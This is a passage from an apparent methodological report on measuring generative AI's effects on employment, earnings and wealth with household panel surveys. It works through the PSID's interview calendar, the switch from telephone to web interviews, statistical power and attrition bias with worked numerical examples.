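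Following the same people removes fixed differences between AI users and non-users, but not changes that happen around the time people start using AI. For example, an office worker might be promoted in 2024 to a job that involves writing reports, start using a chatbot to draft them, and get a raise of $8,000. The regression would count the raise as an effect of AI, although it came with the promotion.

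The comparison is worse for employment, because only people with jobs can start using AI at work. Suppose a firm has 100 support agents. In 2023 it introduces a chatbot to answer customers and lays off ten agents, none of whom had used AI themselves. In 2024, 45 of the remaining 90 start using AI. In 2026 all 90 still have jobs, and the ten are still out of work.

- Users with a job: 45 of 45, or 100 percent.
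- Non-users with a job: 45 of 55, or 82 percent.

AI use appears to protect jobs, even though ten of the 100 agents lost their jobs because of AI. Exposure scores avoid this problem because all 100 agents have the same score from the start.

People also start using AI at different dates, and the standard regression handles this badly. Suppose AI raises a worker's pay by $1,000 for each year of use. Ana starts at the beginning of 2023 and Ben at the beginning of 2026. From 2024 to 2026 the effect on Ana's pay grows from $2,000 to $4,000, while the effect on Ben's goes from zero to $1,000. A regression that treats Ana as Ben's comparison, because her status did not change in that period, would conclude that AI cost him $1,000:

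$1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000.

Statisticians now have methods that compare new AI users only with people who have not started yet. This comparison group shrinks as AI spreads, and people who still don't use AI in 2028 may be unusual in other ways. With interviews two years apart, researchers would also know only roughly when someone started, unless the questionnaire asked for the date.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has similar problems. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard the comparison as promising, but point out that firms choose when to adopt, surveys measure adoption poorly, and firms may change their hiring before they adopt. So the exposure regression is the better starting point for a household panel, and AI use can then help explore why the gap opened.

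### The PSID's calendar

The PSID asks people about their current job but about their earnings in earlier calendar years, so the 2023 wave records jobs held after ChatGPT's release and earnings mostly from before it.

| Wave | Months of interviews | Job status | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | February to December 2019 | before ChatGPT | 2018, and 2017 |
| 2021 | March to December 2021 | before | 2020, and 2019 |
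| 2023 | March to December 2023 | 4 to 13 months after | 2022, and 2021 |
| 2025 | March to December 2025 | 2 to 3 years after | 2024, and 2023 |

The 2023 wave records earnings for 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, so only one month of those earnings could reflect it. A copywriter who earned $52,000 in 2022, lost her job in May 2023 and gave her interview that September would be recorded as out of work with earnings of $52,000. A researcher who treated the 2023 wave as "after AI" for earnings would find almost no effect, even if AI had changed earnings substantially during 2023.

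The base year therefore has to differ by outcome. For job status it is the 2021 wave, when the pandemic was still disrupting work. For earnings it can be 2022, with 2021 as a check. Earnings for 2020 are a poor starting point because in that year, the worst of the pandemic, restaurant workers and others in jobs less exposed to AI lost far more work than people who could work from home.

The 2025 wave of the PSID is the first to cover earnings for a full year after the release, but it is not yet available in final form. In January 2026, PSID's *Panel Study of Income Dynamics News* (2026) announced an early file on the 8,345 families who took part in both 2023 and 2025. Its listed topics include housing, mortgage distress and wealth, but not jobs or earnings. At the start of December 2026, PSID was still offering this preliminary file. It had also released early data from the 2025 interviews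 with young adults, without the answers about employment.

The manual for the 2023 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) is dated May 2025, 17 months after interviewing ended. If the 2025 wave takes as long, its manual will appear around May 2027. Until then, PSID data can show who was out of work in 2023 but almost nothing about AI's effect on pay.

### The switch from telephone to web

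In 2019 the PSID did 96 percent of its interviews by telephone. Beaule and colleagues report that about 40 percent of families answered on the web in 2021 and about 73 percent in 2023, although their count of telephone interviews implies that the 2021 share was about a third. The move to the web therefore happened at almost the same time as the arrival of generative AI.

People sometimes answer differently without an interviewer, particularly about sensitive matters. In a Pew Research Center experiment, 15 percent of people assigned to a telephone survey reported getting financial help from a relative in the past year, compared with 26 percent of those assigned to a web survey.

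The year effect would remove this difference if everyone had switched at the same rate. But office workers, who have high exposure scores, probably moved to the web faster than cooks or drivers. Suppose 85 percent of exposed families and 60 percent of the others answered on the web in 2023, and that the web raises reports of family help by 11 percentage points, as in Pew's experiment. Then reports of help would have risen more among exposed families by

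11 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 2.75 points.

A researcher could easily take this as evidence that AI had made exposed workers rely on relatives, even if no family's circumstances had changed.

Whether people answer online or by telephone may also affect what they say about the future. *Data quality and response distributions in a mixed-mode survey* (2022) describes a randomized experiment in the Health and Retirement Study, a panel of older Americans. People asked to answer on the web first gave more pessimistic answers about the future than people in the telephone group. If workers seem gloomier about their job prospects in 2023 than in 2019, part of the reason could be that more of them answered online.

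The switch could also hide an effect. *Web Development in the PSID* (McGonagle, Freedman and Griffin, 2017) describes a trial web version that used separate questions instead of the telephone interview's event history calendar, because an online calendar would have taken too much development and testing. Without an interviewer to prompt them, people may forget a few weeks out of work between two jobs.

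The trial also tested occupation reports, on which the exposure scores depend. In 2015 and again in 2016, 59 people described their own job, and 39 of them also described their spouse's or partner's. They spoke to an interviewer the first time and typed their answers the second time. None of the 98 jobs had changed between the two reports. The typed descriptions were about a third as long as the spoken ones. An expert coder, who did not know who had given each description or whether it was spoken or typed, assigned the same three-digit occupation code to both versions in 73.5 percent of cases. For the other 26 jobs, a panel would show a change of occupation that never happened. Some of these false changes would probably also appear between two telephone interviews, which the trial did not compare.

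Wrong codes shrink the estimated effect of AI. Suppose a tenth of the people in each exposure group really belong in the other, and the true employment gap between the groups is 10 points. The measured gap would be

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points.

The actual loss may be smaller, since 88 percent of the codes matched on the first digit and occupations with similar codes often have similar exposure scores. Researchers can also use occupations from 2019, when nearly everyone answered by telephone.

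The PSID introduced web interviews partly through an experiment. In 2021, staff randomly assigned 7,938 families from the 2019 wave to two groups, inviting 3,179 to answer on the web first and calling the other 4,759 first (McGonagle and Sastry 2023, *Transitioning to a Mixed-Mode Study Design in a National Household Panel Study*). Any difference between the two groups' answers, beyond chance, must come from which method was offered first.

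Some families in each group used the other method, so researchers would need to scale up the difference between the groups. For example, if 80 percent of the web-first group and 10 percent of the telephone-first group answered online, and the groups' answers differed by 7 points, the effect of answering online would be 7 / (0.8 − 0.1) = 10 points. Researchers could calculate this effect separately for exposed and less exposed workers and subtract it from the later results.

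The correction is least certain for 2023, when it matters most. McGonagle and Sastry (2026), in *Meeting Data Collection Goals Quicker*, report that nearly all the families who had taken part in 2021 were asked to use the web first in 2023, so that wave has no randomly assigned telephone group. Researchers would have to assume that the web affected answers in 2023 as it had in 2021, although many families were using it for the second time. Controlling for the method each family used would not be enough, because families had some choice over it.

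### How small an effect could a panel detect?

Suppose a panel includes 300 young workers whose jobs or training expose them to AI and 900 who are less exposed, and that 80 percent of both groups would have jobs without AI. These numbers are illustrative. Suppose also that the design effect is 1.5, meaning that weights and the presence of relatives in the sample make 1,200 people about as informative as 800 people chosen at random. The standard error of the employment gap between the two groups is

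√(1.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1/300 + 1/900)) = 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points.

By the usual convention, the smallest gap a study can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors, which is about 9 points here. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

The payroll data show 19 percent fewer young workers in exposed jobs than if they had kept pace with others. If everyone missing were out of work, the exposed group's employment rate would fall about 15 points from 80 percent, and the panel would probably detect it. If three-quarters of them had found other work, the gap would be about 4 points, and the panel would have only about a one-in-five chance of a statistically significant result. A significant result would also overstate the gap, because an estimate has to exceed 6.4 points to be significant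 in this sample, more than one and a half times the true gap.

The panel would need about five times as many young workers, or 6,300, to detect a 4-point gap reliably. Combining several waves would help, but less than adding the same number of observations from new people, because someone who is out of work in one wave is more likely to be out of work in the next.

The event study would use changes since the base year, which may make its estimates less precise. If the correlation between having a job in the base year and having one in the later year is 0.5, the smallest detectable gap is still 9 points, but at 0.3 it rises to 11. A correlation of 0.3 is plausible because young people move in and out of work often.

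Effects on earnings are no easier to detect. If pay has a standard deviation of $30,000 and a person's pay in the two years has a correlation of 0.8, the same sample could reliably detect only relative losses of about $4,300 a year or more, which is 9 percent of a $50,000 salary. The Danish researchers, with 25,000 respondents, could rule out average changes larger than 2 percent. A panel the size of the PSID is therefore better suited to finding large losses, or to studying what happens to families after them, than to showing that AI has had no effect.

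### Wealth

Wealth is what a family owns minus what it owes. AI could reduce it through lost earnings, but slowly. If a worker's pay falls by $6,000 a year and the family spends $4,000 less and takes the other $2,000 from savings, it is $4,000 poorer after two years. In the web trial, the 60 homeowners with complete answers reported a median rise of $24,500 in the value of their homes between 2013 and 2015, about six times that $4,000 loss.

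Missing answers can also distort measures of wealth. When a family gives the value of its house but not its mortgage, PSID staff use the mortgage from the previous wave, if there is one. If a family borrowed against its home after a layoff and left the mortgage question blank, the data would show no new debt. For savings, shares and other assets, staff copy an answer from a similar family, which can make a family's wealth appear to jump when it hasn't. The final files flag the answers that staff filled in, so researchers can repeat their analysis without them. The early 2025 file has no filled-in answers, so comparing it directly with the completed 2023 data could show false changes.

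The move to the web appears to matter less for wealth than for some other topics. In the experiment with older Americans, the web-first group was slightly less likely to report owning assets, but there was no detectable effect on the amounts that owners reported. Still, if two in every 100 families fail to mention shares worth $80,000, measured average wealth falls by $1,600, or 40 percent of the loss in the example above.

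Average wealth is a poor measure because a few families own so much. If one of 300 exposed families sells a business for $6 million, the group's average rises by $20,000. Researchers can study the median instead, or the share of families with less than, say, two months' income in savings. That share is probably the best guide to whether families can cope with losing a job.

The PSID has few very rich families. If its 9,152 families were a perfect cross-section of the country, only about 92 would be in the richest 1 percent, and the true number is smaller because the PSID includes extra low-income families. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances, which runs every three years, uses tax records to find and include extra wealthy families, so it is much better for measuring whether AI is concentrating wealth at the top. But it normally interviews new families each time, so it cannot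 show whether a family got richer or poorer after a job loss.

AI can also raise people's wealth through share prices, which has little to do with their exposure to AI at work. Suppose optimism about AI raises share prices by 15 percent. An exposed analyst with $100,000 in shares gains $15,000, and a less exposed mechanic with $10,000 gains $1,500. Because the analyst gains $13,500 more, the regression's estimate of the effect of exposure on wealth could be positive even if the analyst's pay had fallen by $6,000.

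To separate these effects, researchers could add each family's shareholdings before November 2022, multiplied by the year indicators, to the regression. The coefficient on exposure would then compare people in different occupations who started with similar shareholdings. The PSID records the value of a family's shares and individual retirement accounts separately, but these totals don't show how much is in AI companies. Researchers would also have to estimate how much the market would have risen without AI.

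Reported wealth also depends on the interview date. US share prices fell sharply in early April 2025 and recovered within about three months. Two families with the same investments could have reported quite different amounts if one answered that April and the other in December. Families who answer on the web tend to finish sooner, so the switch from telephone to web may also have led some families to answer when share prices were different.

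### Measures that go out of date

Panels usually keep the wording of questions the same for decades, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in people's lives. But as AI changes, the same answer can come to describe a different activity. Someone who used generative AI every day in 2023 was probably asking a chatbot for text. By 2026 the same person could be leaving an AI system to work alone on a programming project for hours, and the panel would record daily use in both years.

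Updating a survey's wording can make AI use appear to rise when it hasn't. The first Danish survey, in 2023, covered only ChatGPT, while the second, in 2024, covered all AI chatbots. If 40 percent of workers used ChatGPT and another 5 percent used only other chatbots in both years, measured use would rise from 40 to 45 percent.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes opening each set of AI questions with a short definition and a list of products such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, but warns that both may need updating. For its yearly survey, it suggests asking separately about chatbots, image generators, AI features inside other software, and systems that try to carry out long projects on their own. Separate questions would let researchers track each kind of tool as people start or stop using it. When the wording has to change, a panel could give the old version to a random half of its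 members for one wave and the new version to the rest, to measure how much the change affects answers.

Exposure scores become outdated as AI improves. Suppose two occupations scored 0.2 and 0.7 in 2023, but by 2028 AI can do so much more that their true scores are 0.5 and 0.8. If full exposure still lowers a worker's earnings by $6,000 a year, the gap between the two occupations' losses is now 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800. A researcher using the old scores would divide this by 0.5 and estimate the loss from full exposure at $3,600. The effect of full exposure would seem to have weakened by 40 percent, when it was unchanged and the gap had narrowed because exposure rose more in the comparison occupation.

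Scores based on how people use AI are easier to update, but harder to compare over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies the tasks people give to Anthropic's model Claude. Its March 2025 release covers only the consumer app, while later ones also include companies' software that calls the model automatically, so an occupation's score could rise between releases even if workers did nothing differently. Scores from after 2022 may also partly reflect cuts that firms had already made, as Hartley and colleagues suspected of their own results.

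The safest course is probably to run the analysis with scores from several dates and report all the results. Keeping people's original job descriptions would also help. The PSID asks people to describe their occupation and main duties in their own words before staff assign a code, so a researcher in 2035 with permission to use those answers could score the tasks against whatever AI can do by then. The shorter descriptions that people type on the web would provide less detail for this.

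## Who leaves a long panel, and how quickly?

A panel can lose a few percent of its members at each wave and still be useful for decades, but the losses add up, and some kinds of people leave much faster than others. In 2023, PSID staff interviewed 94 percent of the core families (those descended from the 1968 sample) that had taken part in 2021, but only 52 percent of the new households that members of core families had set up.

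### Why people stop taking part

Lemay studied the 18,191 people who took part in the first wave of the PSID and recorded why each of them first missed a wave. The table adds up his counts to 2005.

| Outcome by 2005 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never missed a wave | 3,940 | 22 percent |
| Refused | 4,809 | 26 percent |
| Lost contact | 3,634 | 20 percent |
| Died | 3,049 | 17 percent |
| Became ineligible | 1,092 | 6 percent |
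| Dropped by staff in the 1997 cut | 1,667 | 9 percent |

Some people who missed a wave came back later. Including them, 4,966 original members were taking part in 2005, or 27 percent.

Staff can usually locate people who refuse to take part, so they can ask again or offer more money. The PSID's basic payment rose from $5 in 1968 to $80 in 2023, and some core families received up to $150. Refusals would matter for research on AI if people became less willing to talk about their work after losing it.

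People the staff cannot find have often moved, and a worker who loses a job may well move to look for another or to save on rent. Lemay therefore suggests that preventing lost contact might do more to reduce bias than preventing refusals. Tracing people takes a lot of effort. In 2019, 57 percent of PSID interviews took eight or more calls, emails or texts to complete. The share fell to 34 percent in 2023, when most families answered on the web.

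Deaths do not bias a study of people now living in the country, because those who die leave the population as well as the panel. A study of lifetime earnings could still be biased, because poorer people tend to die younger. Staff also miss some deaths, especially of people who lived alone, and record them as lost contact. Suppose 100 people joined a panel, 20 have died and 50 still answer. The response rate among survivors is 50/80, or 63 percent. If staff know about only ten of the deaths, they will calculate 50/90, or 56 percent.

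A member becomes ineligible when the study's rules exclude them. In the PSID this happened to children who left home before 18 or whose guardians died, because staff do not interview minors. Keeping such children in the study requires a change in the rules, such as the 1993 change for children who go to live with a nonsample parent, because better tracing or higher payments would not make them eligible.

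### How small losses add up

If a panel keeps a share *r* of its members from each wave to the next, the share who have taken part in all of the next *n* waves is *r*ⁿ. With 96 percent staying each time, the share after ten waves is

0.96¹⁰ = 0.66,

or about two-thirds. Small changes in the rate make a large difference. After ten waves a panel would have 74 percent of its members left if it kept 97 percent each time, and 54 percent if it kept 94 percent.

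The PSID now interviews families every two years. Multiplying the core reinterview rates for the six waves from 2001 to 2011 gives 82 percent, which is roughly the share of families from the 1999 wave who would have answered every time. The same calculation for the six waves from 2013 to 2023 gives 67 percent. Both figures assume that all families are equally likely to leave, although families who have stayed for decades are probably less likely to leave than newer ones.

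Heeringa, Chang and Johnson (2018), in *1968-2015 Cumulative Response Rates for 1968 Sample Persons*, estimated the share of surviving original members who were still taking part, using weights to adjust for the oversampling of low-income families. The share was 92 percent in 1969, 67 percent in 1984, 52 percent in 2007 and 40 percent in 2015. It fell by only 4 points from 1997 to 2007, then by 11 points in the next eight years. In 2015 it was 33 percent among members whose family had a Black head in 1968 and 42 percent among everyone else. The gap had already reached 10 points by 1984.

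These shares leave out families who never took part at all. According to Lemay, 77 percent of the households chosen for the national sample gave a first interview. In 2015, 41 percent of the survivors from those households were still answering. So staff were interviewing roughly

0.77 × 0.41 = 32 percent

of the surviving people they had originally hoped to follow.

In 2023, 2,647 original members remained, 15 percent of the number in 1968. Deaths and the 1997 cut account for part of that decline, so the figure understates how well the study has kept its members.

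### The households that the PSID now misses most

The table shows the percentage of core families that gave an interview in four waves, from the response rates in Beaule and colleagues.

| Type of family | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed in the previous wave | 97.0 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 |
| New split-offs | 88.7 | 77.3 | 62.7 | 51.9 |
| Missed the previous wave | 53.5 | 43.1 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
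| All core families | 94.7 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 |

The reinterview rate, in the first row, was above 95 percent for core families in every wave from 1970 to 2011, but it has been below 95 percent in every wave since 2013. The average over the study's whole history is still above 95 percent. *The Extraordinary Value of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID)* (2026), a statement issued in June by two committees of the American Economic Association, says that the rate has stayed above 95 percent. It gives no dates, so the committees may have been thinking of the long record. Small differences in the rate matter because a panel that reinterviews 94 percent of families loses twice as many per wave as one that reinterviews 97 percent.

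The reinterview rate also leaves out split-offs, whose response rate has fallen much further. The rate for new core split-offs fell from 89 percent in 2009 to 52 percent in 2023. That is the lowest rate Beaule and colleagues report for any wave, below the 60 percent of 1969. The switch to web interviews cannot explain the whole decline, because the rate had already dropped from 85 percent in 2011 to 65 percent in 2019.

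Some split-offs are people leaving a marriage, but many are young adults who have left their parents' home, often because they have started work. Suppose 200 people aged 23 belong to core families, and half of them have just moved out. At the 2023 rates, staff would obtain information on 94 of those still at home and 52 of those who had left. A researcher who did not correct for this would conclude that 36 percent of the group had moved out, rather than 50 percent.

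The evidence of harm from AI is strongest for workers of about this age. Most of them start giving the PSID a full job history only when they set up their own household, and the study now loses almost half of them at that point.

Staff try again in the next wave. If the split-offs they missed in 2023 respond like other core families that have missed a wave, about 41 percent of them will take part on the second attempt, and 72 percent of all the split-offs will have given at least one interview. Unbroken records will be much rarer. Suppose that from 2025 onward, 94 percent of families stay from each wave to the next. Of every 100 established core families interviewed in 2021, about 74 would answer in all five waves from 2023 to 2031. Of every 100 split-offs due for a first interview in 2023, only about 40 would:

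0.519 × 0.94⁴ = 0.41.

Immigrant families who joined in 2017 are even harder to keep. In 2023, staff interviewed 86 percent of those who took part in the previous wave and 36 percent of their split-offs.

### Which circumstances predicted exit

Lemay estimated how each circumstance that original members reported in one wave was related to their odds of leaving by the next. He analyzed each kind of exit separately, which changed the results considerably.

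Members whose family owned its home had 57 percent lower odds of losing contact than similar renters, but were just as likely to refuse. If 2 percent of renters lost contact in each wave, about 0.9 percent of similar owners would. After ten waves, 18 percent of the renters and 8 percent of the owners would be gone. Lemay attributes the difference to owners moving less often. Workers in their twenties are more likely to rent, which is probably one reason they are hard to keep in a panel.

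Men had 48 percent higher odds of losing contact than women, and members of families with a Black head had 78 percent higher odds than those with a white head. Neither group was more likely to refuse. Members who had been in an institution, such as a prison, a hospital or the armed forces, were also more likely to lose contact but no more likely to refuse.

The odds of refusing the next interview were 46 percent higher if someone other than the family's head had answered the last one. Families with a child under six had lower odds of both refusing and losing contact. If the head had a college degree rather than a high school diploma, the odds of losing contact were 39 percent lower and the odds of refusing were 33 percent lower. Many of the workers most exposed to AI have degrees, which should make them easier to keep in a panel than the clerical and factory workers of earlier decades.

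These results come from what people reported before they left. If a woman gave an interview in 2001, lost her job in 2002 and could not be found in 2003, the data would show an employed person who disappeared. Lemay thinks that events after the last interview cause many exits, and that researchers would need outside records to test this. His analysis by type of exit also did not include employment or income.

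### Panels in other countries

*Annual Report on Trends in Panel Attrition in Understanding Society, 2026 Edition* (Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn, 2026) covers losses from Britain's household panel up to 2025. Australia's equivalent, the HILDA survey (Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia), began in 2001, added a second sample in 2011 and interviews people every year. *Living in Australia* (Department of Social Services) reports HILDA's attrition up to 2022. The table shows the percentage of each sample's original members who were still taking part after the same number of years.

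| Sample | After 1 year | After 6 years | After 11 years | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSID, from 1968 | 92 | 81 | 73 | 40 (2015) |
| Australia, from 2001 | 87 | 74 | 69 | 54 (2022) |
| Australia, from 2011 | 92 | 79 | 64 | 64 (2022) |
| Britain, from 2009 | 78 | 51 | 37 | 33 (2023–25) |
| Britain, from 2022 | 68 | – | – | 68 (2023–25) |

The PSID's lead over Australia in keeping participants is smaller than it looks, because the surveys count different people. The PSID counts everyone in a family as taking part if one adult answers, and its original members included children, 98 percent of whom were still in the study in 1969. The Australian and British figures cover people old enough for their own interview, although the British ones also count adults for whom a relative answered. Among PSID members aged 18 to 39 in 1968, 88 percent were still taking part after one year, 77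 percent after six and 70 percent after eleven, which is close to the shares in the older Australian sample.

In the NLSY97, 73 percent of the original members still answered after 26 years, compared with 54 percent in Australia after 21 years. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel regularly adds new random samples, according to DIW Berlin's *SOEP-Core v40.1i (Update, Data 1984-2023, International Edition)*, so its total size depends on additions as well as losses. A fair comparison would have to follow each sample separately.

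The British panel lost far more people at the start. A review for the country's social science funder, ESRC (2022), suggested that the panel's later start or different design might explain why its second-wave losses were higher than those of household panels abroad. The newest British sample lost even more, with 32 percent of its members gone by the second wave. However, interviewers recruited the earlier sample face to face, while about two-thirds of the households chosen for the newest one began with a letter inviting them to answer on the web.

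Even established panels have had more trouble keeping respondents recently. In Australia, the share of people who answered again a year later fell from 96.7 percent in 2019 to 93.4 percent in 2022.

Cabrera-Álvarez and Lynn also break down the losses by what people reported at their first interview. In the sample that began in 2009, 38 percent of those who had a paid job then were still taking part in the newest wave, compared with 22 percent of the unemployed and 20 percent of full-time students. The share was 42 percent for people with a degree and 22 percent for those with no qualifications. The gap between these two groups grew from 4 points at the second wave to 21 points by the fifteenth.

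Age makes about as much difference. Of people in their twenties at the first interview, 23 percent are still taking part, compared with 44 percent of those in their fifties. The sample recruited from 2022 began with about 1,300 people aged 16 to 29, and about 780 of them answered a second time. Those 780 are already well below the 1,200 young workers in the earlier illustration, who were enough to detect an employment gap of about 9 points.

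## When does attrition bias the estimated effect of AI, and in which direction?

A panel can lose half its members without biasing an estimate, or lose a twentieth of them and get a badly wrong answer. It depends on how the people who leave differ from those who stay. For an average, such as the employment rate,

error = share who left × (average among stayers − average among leavers).

If half of 1,000 workers drop out of the panel and 90 percent of both halves have jobs, the error in the estimated employment rate is 0.5 × 0 = 0, although the estimate becomes less precise. If only 50 drop out but none of them has a job, while all 950 who stay do, the error is 0.05 × 100 = 5 percentage points, and researchers would see no unemployment.

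Researchers don't interview people who have left a panel, so they have to infer what happened to them. Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998), in *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, did this for the PSID from 1968 to 1989. They found that the study had lost about half its original members, mostly poorer people, but that the remaining sample still represented the country well.

### What the panel knew before someone left

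Let A = 1 for a person who has left the panel and A = 0 for one who still answers. The outcome *y* might be having a job in 2027, *x* is the person's AI exposure, and *z* is anything else the panel recorded earlier, such as past pay or home ownership. Fitzgerald and colleagues define selection on observables as the case in which

Pr(A = 0 | *y*, *x*, *z*) = Pr(A = 0 | *x*, *z*).

Attrition involves selection on unobservables if, among people with the same exposure to AI and the same past record, those who now have a job are more or less likely to answer the survey than those who don't.

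Suppose a panel follows 200 exposed workers with identical records, and half of them have jobs in 2027. If 80 of the 100 with jobs and 80 of the 100 without jobs answer the survey, the panel gives the correct employment rate of 50 percent. If 90 with jobs and 70 without jobs answer, it gives 56 percent. Researchers get 160 answers in both cases, so they can't tell from the response rate whether having a job affected who answered.

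Attrition can also cause bias when it depends on characteristics the survey has recorded, which is called selection on observables. If low-paid workers leave the panel more often and are also more likely to lose their jobs, the panel will overstate employment. But researchers know the past pay of everyone who left, so they can give the remaining low-paid workers more weight.

The same distinction can be written as two equations:

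*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + ε

A\* = δ₀ + δ₁*x* + δ₂*z* + *v*, where the person leaves if A\* is above zero.

ε is everything else that affects the outcome, and *v* is everything else that affects leaving. Under selection on unobservables, the two are related. For example, a layoff in 2026, after the last interview, leaves a worker without a job and may also make her harder to find. Under selection on observables, *v* is unrelated to ε, but *z* is related to it. Which case applies depends partly on the questionnaire. If the panel asks whether a worker's employer has brought in AI, the answer is part of *z*. Otherwise, it is unobserved.

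### Why the PSID still matched the country in 1989

By 1989 the PSID had lost 51 percent of its original members, or 44 percent of those Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated to be still alive. The table covers men aged 25 to 64 who headed a household in 1968 and compares those who later left the panel with those who stayed. Incomes are in 1982 dollars.

| In 1968 | Men who stayed | Men who left |
|---|---|---|
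| Average labor income | $21,345 | $17,011 |
| Less than 12 years of schooling | 31.5 percent | 52.5 percent |
| Owned their home | 74.9 percent | 62.9 percent |
| Married | 95.8 percent | 90.1 percent |

Fitzgerald and colleagues then tested how well such characteristics predicted who would leave. Many were related to leaving, but most dropout looked random because together the characteristics explained very little of it. The R-squared, a measure of fit from 0 to 1, was about 0.07 at most.

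They also used a test from an earlier study of the PSID by Becketti and others, estimating the same 1968 earnings regression for the whole sample and for only those who would stay until 1989. Men with a college degree earned about 31 percent more than similar high school graduates in the whole sample and 33 percent more among the stayers, a negligible difference. The stayers' pay was about 6 percent higher than the whole sample's, after allowing for schooling, age, race and region. Dropout therefore changed the estimated level of earnings more than the estimated gaps between groups. That is encouraging for research on AI, because the effect of exposure in an event study is a gap between groups. But the test compared gaps by schooling, race and age in 1968, before anyone had left, so it may not be a good guide to a shock that itself makes people leave.

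As an outside check, they compared the PSID with the CPS, which does not have the same long-run losses. In 1989 the average wages of male household heads in the two surveys were within $500 of each other. This is surprising because the table shows that the leavers had earned about $4,300 less than the stayers in 1968. About half had left, so by the formula above the stayers' average should have been roughly $2,200 too high.

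Their explanation is that many people left when their earnings were temporarily low. A man might usually earn $20,000 but earn $14,000 in the year he stops answering. If his pay then returns to $20,000, his absence has little effect on average earnings in the 1989 survey, because he earns about as much as the men who stayed. Good luck also fades, and the men who stayed had lost part of their 1968 advantage by 1989. Among men who were 25 to 40 in 1968 and still answering in 1989, labor income had grown much more slowly than the earnings of men the same age in the CPS, although the two surveys measured pay somewhat differently. Marriage rates had also fallen faster among the men who stayed than among those in the CPS.

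The PSID's weights made only a small difference. Part of the remaining gap came from people who had immigrated since 1968, whom the PSID did not cover.

Lemay repeated the analysis and got results close to the originals, though he thinks characteristics measured in 1968 are a poor guide to why someone leaves decades later. In the late 1990s the Census Bureau reviewed studies of the PSID, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth and the Survey of Income and Program Participation. The studies had found that poorer people were more likely to drop out, but that this did not seriously distort the estimates.

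The CPS comparison is less reassuring about changes in people's lives than about averages, because it could confirm how many men had jobs in 1989 but not how many had been out of work for three years running. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that men were more likely to leave the panel if their earnings had fluctuated a lot or had just fallen, if their marriage had just ended, or if they had recently moved. They found no such clear pattern for women. They concluded that the men who stay should show less turnover than men in general, and advised researchers who study such changes to check their results for attrition bias.

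### When the trouble does not fade

The 1998 explanation works if people recover. Suppose instead that AI permanently displaces 100 of 1,000 exposed workers. Each displaced worker has an 85 percent chance of staying in the panel from one wave to the next, and each of the others has a 95 percent chance. These rates are invented, but the gap between them is plausible. The table shows how many workers would remain if the lower rate applied for only one wave, and if it applied for all five.

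| | Displaced workers still answering | Others still answering | Share displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 10.0 percent |
| After one wave | 85 | 855 | 9.0 percent |
| After five waves, gap for one wave only | 69 | 696 | 9.0 percent |
| After five waves, gap in every wave | 44 | 696 | 6.0 percent |

The last figure comes from

100 × 0.85⁵ / (100 × 0.85⁵ + 900 × 0.95⁵) = 44 / 741 = 6.0 percent.

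A comparison group does not remove this bias, even if displaced workers drop out at the same rates in both groups. Suppose 4 percent of less exposed workers have also permanently lost their jobs. After five waves the panel would show 2.3 percent, so the estimated gap between the groups would be 3.7 points instead of 6. Researchers would miss about 40 percent of the effect.

If all the displaced workers found equally good jobs within a couple of years, a later wave would show nearly the right employment rate despite the missing people. If they never found such jobs, the panel would keep understating the loss, even if dropout had been unusual in only one wave. The 1998 study's reassuring result therefore need not carry over to lasting losses like those of the displaced workers in Pennsylvania, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding of the study.

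The PSID's averages for 1989 matched the CPS, but they could have done so even if the panel had lost many of the workers displaced in the mass layoffs of the early 1980s. Some of those layoffs did lasting damage, but displaced workers were a small part of the population. If 5 percent of men had lost $5,000 a year each, average pay would have fallen by $250, and losing a third of these men from the panel would have shifted the average by only about $80, too little for the CPS comparison to detect. A study of workers in exposed jobs would have a much higher share of displaced people, and so a larger error.

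### What person effects remove

Person effects remove some of this bias by comparing each person's pay with their own earlier pay, so it does not matter if low earners leave the panel more often, as long as their pay would have changed as much as everyone else's.

In the table below, 50 people earn $40,000 and 50 earn $60,000 before AI arrives. In every row AI reduces average pay by $2,000, but the rows differ in who loses pay and who drops out of the panel.

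| Who loses pay, and who leaves | Change in average pay, without person effects | Change with person effects |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses $2,000; half the low earners leave | +$1,333 | −$2,000 |
| Low earners lose $3,000 and high earners $1,000; half the low earners leave | +$1,667 | −$1,667 |
| 20 people, ten from each pay group, lose $10,000; half of those 20 leave | −$1,111 | −$1,111 |

Person effects give the right answer in the first row. In the second row, they correct most of the error, but the estimated effect is still too small because many of the workers whom AI hurt most have left the panel. Researchers could fix this by giving more weight to the low earners who remain. In the third row, person effects make no difference, since people left because of the change itself.

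In *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*, Ziliak and Kniesner (1998) used the PSID to study how much prime-age men work. They found that dropout mattered little because the person effects absorbed its influence. That is reassuring for questions about ordinary changes in hours, but less so for questions about layoffs, because a layoff can lead a man to leave the study within the same year.

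Attrition is hardest to correct for when people lose a job after their last interview and then leave the panel. If an office manager did this, her final record would show a settled worker, so weighting the remaining members by their past circumstances would replace her with office managers who still have jobs. Fitzgerald and colleagues class such shocks as unobservable, and they studied a period when the PSID interviewed people every year. With two years between interviews, people have more time to lose a job and leave the panel. They also have more time to find a new job and settle down before staff call again, so the longer gap does not necessarily make the bias worse.

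*The effect of events between waves on panel attrition* (Trappmann, Gramlich and Mosthaf, 2015) uses administrative records linked to a German panel to track changes even among people who had stopped answering. Changes in employment, benefits or household make-up affected whether interviewers reached people at the next wave and whether they agreed to take part. A large part of the effect came from families who had moved and were harder to contact. The panel could therefore give biased estimates of how much people's lives had changed, and its weights reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

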